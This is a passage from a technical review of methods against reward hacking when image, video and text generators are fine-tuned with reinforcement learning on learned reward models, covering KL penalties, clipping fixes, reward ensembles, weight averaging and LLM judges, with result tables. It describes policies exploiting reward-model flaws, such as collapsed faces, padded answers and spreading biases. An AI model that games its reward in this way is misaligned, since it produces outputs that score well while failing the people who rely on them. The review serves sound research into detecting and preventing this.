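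| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

In text rendering, GARDO gained almost as much accuracy as unpenalised GRPO without lowering the HPSv3 score. On GenEval, it recovered most of the lost HPSv3 score but stayed below the base model's. PickScore shows the same pattern, at 22.41 for text rendering and 22.34 for GenEval, compared with 22.40 for the base model.

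*GARDO* also reports the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen metrics. They are weaker evidence because the method uses them during training to select which images get the penalty, so a policy can avoid the penalty by scoring well on both. HPSv3 and PickScore are not used this way.

The variety bonus accounts for a good part of the result, raising HPSv3 by 0.53 in text rendering and 0.66 on GenEval. The experiments don't test a penalty on a random 10% of images, so they don't show how much the disagreement score contributes.

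A uniform penalty scored higher on HPSv3 than GARDO in both tasks but improved the proxy score less. GARdO most clearly beat the uniform penalty in the DiffusionNFT experiment, where GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 in 400 steps. The uniform penalty reached 0.90 and 10.04 after three times as many steps. GARDO still reduced diversity in that experiment, from 21.84 to 14.57.

### GRPO-Guard: repairing the clipping

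PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy through clipping. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they couldn't explain why. In flow models, clipping largely fails to restrain the policy on images with positive advantages.

Clipping rarely stops further reinforcement of a high-scoring image, because the probability ratio between the new and old models rarely reaches the upper limit. Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian. If the two models' predictions at a step differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations of the noise, the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of $-\Delta^2/2$ and a standard deviation of $\Delta$. It is therefore positive 31% of the time when $\Delta = 1$ and only 7% of the time when $\Delta = 3$. *GRPO-Guard* measured the ratios in Flow-GRPO and found that no samples crossed the upper limit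 at any step, while many crossed the lower limit at the last step.

GRPO-Guard adds $\Delta^2/2$ back to the logarithm and rescales it so its spread no longer depends on the step's noise level. It also reduces the variation in gradient size across steps, from about twentyfold in Flow-GRPO to 2.5-fold. The method uses no KL penalty.

The table compares it with standard clipping after equal numbers of steps. The base model has a combined gold score of 1.

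| Generator and reward | Proxy, standard | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, standard | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard got better gold scores with nearly equal proxy scores, so the improvement didn't come from optimising less. Its lower learning rate may have contributed. Human judges compared 100 pairs of images per task and preferred GRPO-Guard's images to those from standard clipping.

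On Stable Diffusion, GRPO-Guard prevented nearly all of the quality loss in text rendering but only about a third of it on GenEval. The paper acknowledges that better clipping can't remove faults in the reward itself. The gold score is also an imperfect measure of quality. In the PickScore run with standard clipping, it rose to 1.16 even though the generator drew nearly identical faces and distorted bodies.

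### Staying close to data instead of a model

A standard KL penalty uses the reference model's probabilities to score the policy's own samples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that this reliance on the policy's samples causes reward hacking in diffusion models. A likely reason is that the reference model's predictions become unreliable on images unlike its training images.

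The DDRL method reverses the direction of the divergence and penalises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over a dataset of real or synthetic examples. Minimising this is equivalent to ordinary diffusion training on the dataset, so DDRL adds the usual denoising loss to the reward objective.

Reversing the direction of the divergence changes what the penalty prevents. Suppose a generator matches the data 90% of the time and produces the same absurd, high-scoring image the other 10%. The data-based divergence is about 0.1 nats, however absurd the image is. The standard divergence is about 1.1 nats if the reference model would produce that image once in a million tries, and more if it is rarer. DDRL should therefore be good at preventing the loss of ordinary, varied images, but its formula penalises an occasional strange image less than the standard divergence does.

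*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* reports that DDRL was robust to reward hacking in experiments on large image and video generators, which took more than a million GPU-hours. DDRL can also replace a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. When it started from the pretrained video model, it reached about as high a VideoAlign reward as when supervised fine-tuning came first, with a denoising loss of 0.119 compared with 0.121.

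### Limiting divergence after training

Changing the strength of a training penalty requires a new run, but a constraint applied after training can be adjusted for each image. The simplest way to do this, for models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, is to multiply the adapter's correction by a number between 0 and 1, which moves the model part of the way back towards the original. Jena and colleagues show that, near the optimum, this has the same effect as penalising changes to the weights during training.

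Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, blends the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models at each denoising step:

$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\text{tuned}}(x_t).$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The original model therefore determines the composition, and the fine-tuned model completes the image.

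Jena and colleagues tested the method on two generators and two rewards, and it gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than KL penalties or LoRA scaling. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred its images to those of the unrestrained fine-tuned model for both diversity and quality. The participants didn't compare it with KL penalties or LoRA scaling. One clear weakness is that handing the early steps back to the original model may undo any improvement fine-tuning made in drawing the right number of objects.

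Some methods adjust the random noise from which the generator makes an image, instead of fine-tuning the generator, until the reward is high. Earlier work kept the adjusted noise statistically ordinary. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't enough to keep the image close to the original, because tiny changes in the noise can produce a completely different picture. In a test that rewarded darkness, the earlier method, DNO, produced almost black images that left out the white cat in the prompt.

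MIRA penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. People preferred its images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, although MIRA's had lower rewards. The estimate compares the overall size of the model's predictions with and without MIRA's adjustment, so it could miss a change that leaves their size the same. MIRA is also slow, because it makes 50 adjustments per image and regenerates the image in 100 steps each time.

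### What a constraint costs in legitimate improvement

A KL penalty treats outputs that are rare because they are bad the same as outputs that are rare because the reference model lacks the skill to make them. It therefore limits improvement most on tasks where the reference model rarely succeeds. Suppose an image earns a reward of 1 if it shows the right number of objects and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference model succeeds 28% of the time, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.5$ succeeds 74% of the time. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, the optimal policy with the same penalty succeeds only 7% of the time.

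*GARDO* measured this drawback in a counting experiment. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on prompts with one to nine objects, then also tested it on prompts with ten and eleven. The table shows its accuracy.

| Version | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
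| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty removed nearly three quarters of the improvement on the trained counts and about two thirds of the improvement on ten objects. The weaker penalty lowered the score by 21 points on the trained counts, but by almost nothing on ten or eleven objects. Much of the improvement it prevented may have been specific to the training prompts. GARDO avoided this loss on the trained counts and scored highest on ten objects, as expected of a method that leaves 90% of images unpenalised and keeps updating its reference model.

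*iADD* (2026) compared several methods on another image generator, measuring their diversity at the same reward and their reward at the same diversity. A KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but it didn't match the paper's own method, which doesn't use one.

The penalty only delays some of the improvement it appears to prevent. With DiffusionNFT and a uniform penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, which made up most of the missing improvement. HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 over the same period but stayed above the base model's 9.70. Comparing runs after a fixed number of steps therefore overstates both how much improvement the penalty prevents and how well it protects held-out quality. To measure either effect, a developer needs to plot held-out quality against the proxy score over each full run.

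## Can a better reward model replace distrust of the reward?

Penalties, trust weights and constraints limit the damage from the reward model's errors but don't remove them. If a developer could remove the errors, the policy would have less to exploit and could safely move further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' text experiments give some reason for hope, because larger reward models raised the peak in true quality and training on more comparisons usually helped.

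### Larger visual reward models

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger reward models also help for images and video, using versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each is a vision-language model that takes a prompt, a reference image, a new image and instructions on what to judge. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. Earlier reward models of this kind mostly added an output layer that produces a number. The team expected the yes-or-no format to suit a network pretrained to predict words.

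They fine-tuned generators with ReFL, which backpropagates the reward through the generated image to update the generator's weights. The reference images were the highest-ranked of several that the generator had made before this stage. People then checked whether the fine-tuned generators' images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. For video, they compared how well clips from the fine-tuned and original generators matched the text. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons the fine-tuned generator won minus the percentage it lost.

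| Reward model | Accuracy on outside datasets (%) | FLUX.1-dev, images | Seedream 3.0, images | Seedance 1.0, text-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1 billion | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28 |
| 2 billion | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32 |
| 4 billion | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41 |
| 8 billion | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45 |
| 26 billion | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49 |

The reward model's size mattered more than its output format. Going from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 9.9 points to Seedream's score, but only 2.9 to FLUX's. At 8 billion parameters, switching from a numerical output to the probability of "yes" raised FLUX's score from 70.8 to 71.6 and Seedream's from 80.7 to 81.0. Adding the reference image raised them further, to 73.0 and 81.6.

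Human judgements are better evidence than another reward model's score, and these judgements suggest that larger reward models make fewer mistakes about what an image or video shows. However, they cover only how well the output matches the text. Wu and colleagues leave motion and aesthetics to future work, so a generator could have lost movement or variety without lowering any score in the table.

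### Does sustained reward variance show resistance to hacking?

To assess reward hacking, Wu and colleagues measured the reward's variance over windows of 1,000 training steps. The variance almost disappeared late in training with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models but stayed high with the largest one. They take low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto uniform, high-scoring outputs, and conclude that large reward models resist hacking.

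The inference is weak, partly because the variance mixes differences between prompts with differences between images for the same prompt. Suppose a generator has collapsed so far that it always makes the same picture for a given prompt. If its pictures for three prompts score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the standard deviation is still 0.24, all of it from differences between prompts.

Low variance can also occur because the generator has succeeded. Two images whose log-odds of "yes" are 0 and 1 score 0.50 and 0.73, but two with log-odds of 4 and 5 score 0.982 and 0.993. The same difference in log-odds produces a gap one twentieth as large. A generator that clearly surpasses its reference images will therefore show little variance even if it hasn't exploited the reward model.

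Hacking can even raise the variance. If half of the images exploit a flaw and score 0.99 while the rest score 0.50, the standard deviation is about 0.25. In text, one of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested had high variance and was also hacked. Sustained variance does show that the reward model still distinguishes between outputs, which gives the model being trained something to learn from. To show resistance to hacking, the team would need human ratings of overall quality at several checkpoints of each run.

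### Averaging the weights of several reward models

A larger reward model takes more computation for every output it scores. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to get some of the benefit of an ensemble without the extra computation. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate and sometimes the starting checkpoint. They then averaged the models' weights to get a single network of the original size. This works only if the models share their pretraining, because the average of networks trained from scratch would usually perform badly.

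A simplified two-layer model shows how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. The first layer detects features, the second sets how much each one counts, and a training run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Averaging the scores of many runs scales that feature's contribution by $p_j$. Averaging the runs' weights scales it by $p_j$ in each layer, or $p_j^2$ in total. For a feature that 90% of runs learn, the factor falls from 0.90 to 0.81, and for one that 20% of runs learn, it falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

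Errors specific to one run, such as memorised labelling mistakes, therefore fade faster. With 25% of the training labels swapped, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same two models, and it was more accurate on summaries from other generators.

A feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full weight either way. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested this case with a bias that raised reward model scores. The bias became more common during PPO with all three reward model designs tested, including WARM and InfoRM, and spread much faster with WARM. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced shared errors by using ensemble members with different pretraining, but weight averaging requires members that share their pretraining.

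Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summarisation. A policy trained with it beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the AI labeller that had supplied the training preferences. As an independent check, they also scored the policies with a larger reward model that had different pretraining. That score still collapsed eventually, though averaging more models delayed the collapse. Going from six models to ten delayed it further but did not raise the peak score.

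Averaging the members into a single network also leaves only one score per output, so the developer can no longer lower the reward for outputs the members disagree on or send those outputs to annotators. But a developer who keeps the original members can still score an occasional batch with all of them to see whether disagreement is growing.

### Flattening the reward's response to small changes

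Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the reward model alone and change how the generator uses it. Methods such as ReFL follow the reward's gradient through every pixel, much as an attacker does to fool an image classifier with invisible changes. Kim and Sim therefore train on the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of the image:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right) \;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert.$$

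The last expression is a first-order approximation, and it shows that the method penalises steepness. The method resembles taking the minimum over an ensemble, with slightly altered images in place of the other members.

Each training step generates an image and finds the small change to its pixels that lowers the reward fastest. It finds a similar change to the generator's weights, calculates the gradient with both changes applied, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

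The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the training reward and three ways of following its gradient.

| Version | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
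| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Another table in the paper gives the last figure as 0.932. Flattening raised the training reward as well as both held-out scores, so it didn't work by optimising less. Only AlignProp had pushed a held-out score below the original generator's. The effect was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and flattening brought it to 22.41.

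Kim and Sim also measured steepness during a training run and found correlations of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Measurements tend to change together over the course of one run, so almost any quantity that rose steadily while quality fell would show a similar correlation.

This method can probably remove only very fine errors. The best radius was 0.01, which the formula, as printed, spreads over the 786,432 values of a 512-pixel square image. Each value therefore changes by about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than one brightness level, which is about 0.004. Such a change might remove a reward for invisible patterns, but not one for oversaturated colours. Surprisingly, this small change to the pixels, without the change to the weights, raised AlignProp's training score by nearly six points. Differences between runs may account for part of that gain.

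Liu and colleagues describe in their survey a different way to correct broad stylistic biases, called D²-Align. The method looks for a direction in the reward model's feature space along which high-scoring images cluster, and removes it before calculating the reward.

The evaluation relies mainly on other reward models. Kim and Sim added a study with 17 people, but they treat it only as supporting evidence because it is small. The method needs a reward with a usable gradient, and they leave PPO and DPO to future work.

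### Optimising several rewards together

An image that exploits one reward model may score badly on another, which is why adding ArtifactReward to a preference score improved realism. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training on CLIP's text-matching score alone raised that score by 7.3% after 400 steps but lowered two preference scores by 2.8% and 4.4%. A weighted sum of rewards only partly prevents this because a large gain on one reward can outweigh losses on the others.

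Ba and colleagues blame the use of one target for all prompts, when some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The usual loss is a constant minus the weighted rewards, and the constant has no effect on the gradient. The practical problem is therefore that training pushes every score up without limit. Their method gives each prompt its own finite targets:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and every reward model scores them. An image is on the Pareto front if no other image does at least as well on every reward and better on one.
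2. Training moves the scores of new images towards the front. A technique called optimal transport matches the two sets of scores so that the total squared distance between them is small.
3. At intervals, GPT-4o checks the images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, training drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. (The component weights in TaRoS, by contrast, can shrink but never reach zero.)
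4. Once only dependable reward models remain, the method updates the front from the generator's current images.

The initial targets are about as demanding as best-of-50, which is 2.9 nats from the starting model. This limits how far training can exploit a reward at first. But if one of the 50 images scores highly because of a flaw the reward models share, it also becomes a target.

The team started with four reward models. The process removed CLIP and HPS, which agreed with human preferences on 60% and 73% of pairs, and kept ICT and HP, which agreed on about 88%. One of the two datasets behind these figures comes from the same earlier work as ICT, so the figures may favour ICT.

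After training, 48.0% of images beat the starting model's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% when training used HP alone and 26% to 30% when it used weighted sums of all four rewards. The share that improved on all four was 17.1%, compared with at most 13.7% for the alternatives. If training had changed nothing and the four scores varied independently, about 6% would have improved on all four by chance.

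PickScore, which no version used in training, rose from 22.74 to 22.82, while the weighted sums lowered it slightly. Ten annotators preferred the method's images in 80% of comparisons with a weighted sum, but in only 61% of comparisons with HP alone. Much of the advantage may therefore come from leaving out the weak reward models.

Combining rewards can also amplify noise. Some methods standardise each reward within a group to match their scales before adding them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes groups of four text answers that all passed a format check and differed only slightly in their length scores, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.76. Standardising gave those small differences a large weight. The paper suggests this may be one reason the standardising method did worse than the paper's own method. GRPO's problem with near-ties can thus arise separately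 for each reward.

### Cleaner preference data for video

Some of a reward model's errors come from its labels. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaces comparisons between videos with a simpler task, in which annotators look at one video and mark it pass or fail on physical plausibility, distorted subjects or match with the text. In a test, five annotators agreed 77% of the time on these labels and 55% on comparisons.

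The raw figures exaggerate the improvement. The published statistics imply that chance alone would produce 55% agreement on the pass/fail task and 30% on the comparisons. The new labels are better but still very noisy, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 on the pass/fail task and 0.35 on the comparisons, where 1 is perfect.

The team trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on these labels by pairing any passing video with any failing one, even from a different prompt. This yields many pairs from few labels and determines the reward offset between prompts, which ordinary comparisons within a single prompt leave open.

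But pairing across prompts allows a new shortcut, which is to judge a video by its topic. Suppose half of the videos show landscapes, of which 90% pass, and half show gymnastics, of which 30% pass. A reward model that recognised only the topic would be right on 81% of the pairs. It would be useless for GRPO, which compares videos for the same prompt, so a developer should also test accuracy on pairs that share a prompt.

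Lian and colleagues also pair passing videos with each other and train the reward model to predict a 50% preference. This is meant to remove isolated high scores that a generator could exploit. They don't do this for failing videos, since one may be much worse than another.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could undo this when every video in a group passes, because it would amplify the small differences that remain.

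Lian and colleagues trained the reward model on 250,000 videos. On plausibility and distortion, it was right on 78.5% of test cases from their own videos and 80.1% from other generators, compared with 67.4% and 71.6% for the best alternatives. On matching the text, its accuracy fell from 79.0% on their own videos to 60.3% on the others, where the best alternative did about as well. Cleaner labels therefore didn't make its accuracy on text matching carry over to other generators' videos. They report that the reward model also improved fine-tuning of video generators.

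### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

A reward model that is accurate when fine-tuning starts can be inaccurate on the outputs the policy produces a thousand steps later. To correct this, a developer pauses fine-tuning, collects comparisons of the policy's current outputs, retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons, and resumes. If the policy has learned to pad its answers and annotators dislike the padding, the retrained reward model will give padded answers lower scores.

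This repair targets the errors that the policy is currently exploiting. Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic law assumes that annotators compare responses chosen without knowledge of their rewards, so it doesn't rule out faster progress from comparing responses with suspiciously high scores. Old comparisons are still necessary, because Razin and colleagues' reward model became less accurate on other models' answers when it was trained only on the policy's own.

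Retraining the reward model doesn't remove shortcuts that also fool the annotators, and may reinforce them. The benefit of retraining also shrank with each round in the gold-reward experiments on iterated RLHF. To compare proxy scores across rounds, a developer has to put the reward models on a common scale.

Ramé and colleagues point out the main drawback, which is the continuing need for annotators and computation.

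### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A language model can replace some of the annotators. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combine a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a slow reasoning model that is much better at difficult comparisons. The fast model takes two answers and predicts the difference $d_{ij}$ between their rewards, which avoids the arbitrary offset in single scores. It also produces an epistemic uncertainty, calculated much as in the Bayesian linear head. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which answer is better or calls a tie. With $K$ answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer $i$ is the average difference from the others:

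$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} d_{ij}.$$

The team trained the fast model on 6,766 human comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that combines subtle errors with misleading differences in style. The table gives the percentage of pairs the model judged correctly.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
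| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge captured 69% of the possible improvement, so the uncertainty estimate identifies pairs where the judge helps. Errors that the fast model makes confidently never reach the judge. On the hardest pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.3%, but the judge alone scored 78.9%.

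The gains in fine-tuning were small. On Arena-Hard, where an AI model compares answers to difficult prompts, the policy's win rate was 28.1% when trained without the judge and 29.8% when 18.3% of the training pairs went to the judge. Sending the judge a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. The policies trained for only one pass over about 20,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge prevents a decline later in training.

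Routing also gives doubtful pairs a large reward difference. A win from the judge becomes a difference of $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that is 4.6 points, probably more than the fast model gives most pairs. A biased judge would therefore have a strong influence on the outputs that are hardest to check. Xu and colleagues suggest feeding the judged pairs back into the reward model, or sending the most uncertain ones to people, but they didn't test either idea.

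### What the repairs cost

The table compares the extra work that each repair needs with the cost of two uncertainty methods.

| Method | Before or between runs | During fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 26 instead of 2 billion parameters | A much larger training run | About 13 times the scoring computation |
| Averaged weights | Several reward models to train | One scoring pass |
| Flattened reward | Nothing | Roughly twice the generation and gradient work |
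| Pareto targets | 50 images per prompt, or 12% of training time | About 3% more time per step, plus GPT-4o checks |
| Pass/fail video labels | 250,000 labelled videos | One scoring pass |
| Retraining | New labels and a training run each round | One scoring pass |
| Stronger judge | One pairwise reward model to train | A pass per ordered pair, plus the judge |
| Ensemble of five | Five reward models to train | Five scoring passes |
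| Bayesian linear head | One pass over the training data | One scoring pass and a small calculation |

Of the listed methods that estimate uncertainty for each output, the Bayesian linear head needs the least computation, but it can't detect errors that its features don't reveal. An ensemble can also need less computation than a single large model. Five reward models with 2 billion parameters each take less than half the computation of one with 26 billion. Coste and colleagues practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with five reward models totalling 220 million parameters, though they measured this with a gold reward rather than human judges. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their largest reward model with an ensemble that needs the same computation, so their results don't show which uses it better.

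Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging with a score ensemble of two reward models. Averaging produced better policies with half the scoring computation, but the ensemble was a weak baseline because it had only two members.

The stronger judge takes more time than its share of calls suggests. A group of four answers has 12 ordered pairs, and a group of eight has 56, so even the fast model makes far more evaluations than a model that scores each answer once. The fine-tuning experiment sent 21,363 pairs to DeepSeek-R1, which would take nearly two hours at the 200 requests a minute available in the benchmark tests.

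Labels are often the largest expense, but a developer can reuse them for many training runs. Uncertainty estimates can also make labelling cheaper by showing which outputs are most worth labelling. A developer who trains with averaged weights can still get these estimates cheaply. If the ensemble has six members, scoring 1% of outputs with all six adds about 6% to the scoring cost.

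## Do methods for reward uncertainty transfer between text and images or video?

The formulas carry over unchanged from text to images and video, because the KL-penalised objective is the same and a variance penalty requires only a list of scores. The methods may still work less well for images and video. Disagreement between reward models that indicates errors on text may indicate something else on images, and even an accurate uncertainty estimate may not lead to better images. No published study appears to have applied the same uncertainty method to both a language model and a visual generator, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

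### TextNorm: confidence from contrasting prompts

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on images in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They built a benchmark, TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), with 550 prompts and 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images for each. 150 of the prompts specify one to six of some object, 300 specify two different objects, and 100 come from existing collections. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and a majority approved 42% of the images.

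Their method, TextNorm, compares an image's score on the requested prompt with its scores on similar prompts that mean something else. Simple rules can produce these for counting ("three dogs" instead of "two dogs"), and GPT-4 writes them for more complex prompts. If $x_0$ is the requested prompt and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the contrasting ones, the new reward for image $y$ is

$$r^X(x_0,y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^m e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}},$$

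where the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a lead counts.

One of the paper's examples uses the prompt "a deer and an orange". ImageReward gave the first picture 1.75 for this prompt and 1.45 for the closest alternative, "a deer-like orange". It gave the second picture 0.38 for the same prompt but 1.10 for "a deer". With a made-up temperature of 0.25 and the paper's four contrasting prompts, the normalised rewards are 0.72 for the first picture and 0.05 for the second. PickScore gave the two pictures nearly the same scores, 0.232 and 0.228. With a temperature of 0.01 to suit its narrower scale, both normalised rewards are about 0.31.

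This kind of confidence is about which description fits the image best, not how much relevant data the reward model was trained on. A scorer that reliably mistakes horses for deer would still give an image of a horse a high normalised reward when the prompt asks for a deer.

The formula also removes any part of the score that depends only on the image. Suppose the original score is $a(x,y)+b(y)$, where $b(y)$ is the same for every prompt. Then $e^{b(y)/\tau}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. If a scorer overrates saturated colours by the same amount for every prompt, TextNorm removes that error, but it also removes any credit given in this way for a sharp, well-composed picture.

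Kim and colleagues applied TextNorm to ImageReward and PickScore separately, which put both scores on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and then combined them. They averaged the two scores for prompts with two objects. For other prompts, they also subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average.

The ablation measured how often a matching image outscored a non-matching one for the same prompt. With PickScore alone, the rate was 76.4%. Adding random contrasting prompts lowered it to 64.1%, while contrasting prompts from a language model raised it to 78.0%. Adding ImageReward as a second scorer produced a larger gain, to 82.2%. The ablation doesn't include a plain average of the two original scores, which might have achieved much of the same gain. It also doesn't compare the variance penalty with averaging on the same prompts, so it can't show whether penalising disagreement helped. In text,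 Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

The human evaluation covered three ways of optimising the reward: best-of-n sampling, supervised fine-tuning on the ten highest-scoring of 100 images per prompt, and DDPO. In best-of-n sampling with 16, 64 or 256 images, TextNorm won two to three times as many comparisons on matching the prompt as it lost against ImageReward and PickScore. For the fine-tuned models, three annotators compared 60 sets of four images. After supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm had about twice as many wins as losses on matching the prompt, with similar image quality. After DDPO, its lead on matching was larger, but image quality was worse.

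Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly reflected how well images matched the prompt. The cancellation of $b(y)$ may also have contributed, since it means TextNorm barely rewards image quality itself.

These results are good evidence that TextNorm is a better reward for matching prompts, but weaker evidence that it delays overoptimisation, because people judged only one checkpoint for each reward, and that checkpoint was selected using the reward model's own scores. The test prompts also came from the benchmark used to tune the temperature and the variance penalty.

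### What does disagreement between scorers measure?

The reward models in a text ensemble are usually meant to predict the same preferences, so differences between their scores come from errors. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, used three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

*GARDO* starts from the same idea, the spread among several value functions trained on resampled data. Training these would cost too much for a large image generator, so the method uses the LAION aesthetics predictor and ImageReward instead. That substitution changes what disagreement means. Write each scorer's output as $r_k = q_k + e_k$, where $q_k$ is the quality it is meant to measure and $e_k$ is its error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the qualities, then

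$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(q_1-q_2)+\mathrm{Var}(e_1)+\mathrm{Var}(e_2).$$

The first term is zero for two copies of a text reward model, but it can be the largest for two image scorers with different purposes. If the two qualities have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each error has a variance of 0.25, the variance of the difference is 1.5, and only a third of it comes from error.

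More training data would reduce the two scorers' errors but not the difference in their purposes. A developer could therefore retrain both on more comparisons and see how much they still disagree. Any disagreement that no amount of data removes isn't epistemic uncertainty.

Such disagreement can still be useful, because it can show that an image has improved on one quality while getting worse on another. GARDO uses the extra scorers only to choose which images get a KL penalty. When the team instead added them to the reward, with 80% of the weight on text rendering and 10% on each extra scorer, the generator learned text rendering much more slowly. Using extra scorers to choose which images to penalise may therefore interfere less with the main task than optimising for them does.

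Scorers with different purposes can also all fail to penalise a flawed image. In one pair from Hong and colleagues, the prompt asks for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. HPS scored the flawed image slightly above the clean one, 0.336 to 0.329, while the object detector and the fine-tuned vision-language model each gave the two images the same score. A measure of disagreement between these three scorers would hardly distinguish the images. Text ensembles also have shared errors, as seen in the policies that learned to write lists.

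TextNorm's two scorers, ImageReward and PickScore, are between a retrained ensemble and GARDO's mixture. Both scorers predict human preferences, but they were trained on different datasets and have different backbones.

Differences in taste add to the disagreement. The prompt "three deer" leaves the setting, style and lighting open, so two scorers trained on different people's choices may rank the same correct images differently. A request for a poem also leaves room for taste, but the mathematics problems used in many text experiments do not. Some apparent differences between media may therefore come from the tasks used to test them.

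The conservative fine-tuning method of Uehara and colleagues was closer to the usual text design, because it estimated the uncertainty of one reward model with a single purpose. It lowered the reward for images unlike those in that model's training data.

### Following the reward's gradient into the image

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO learn only from the scores of finished outputs. Some visual methods also use the reward model's gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the score. Reward feedback learning (ReFL) does this in four steps:

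1. The generator removes most of the noise without recording gradients.
2. It makes a late denoising step with gradients switched on and produces an image.
3. The reward model scores the image.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score through the image into the generator's weights.

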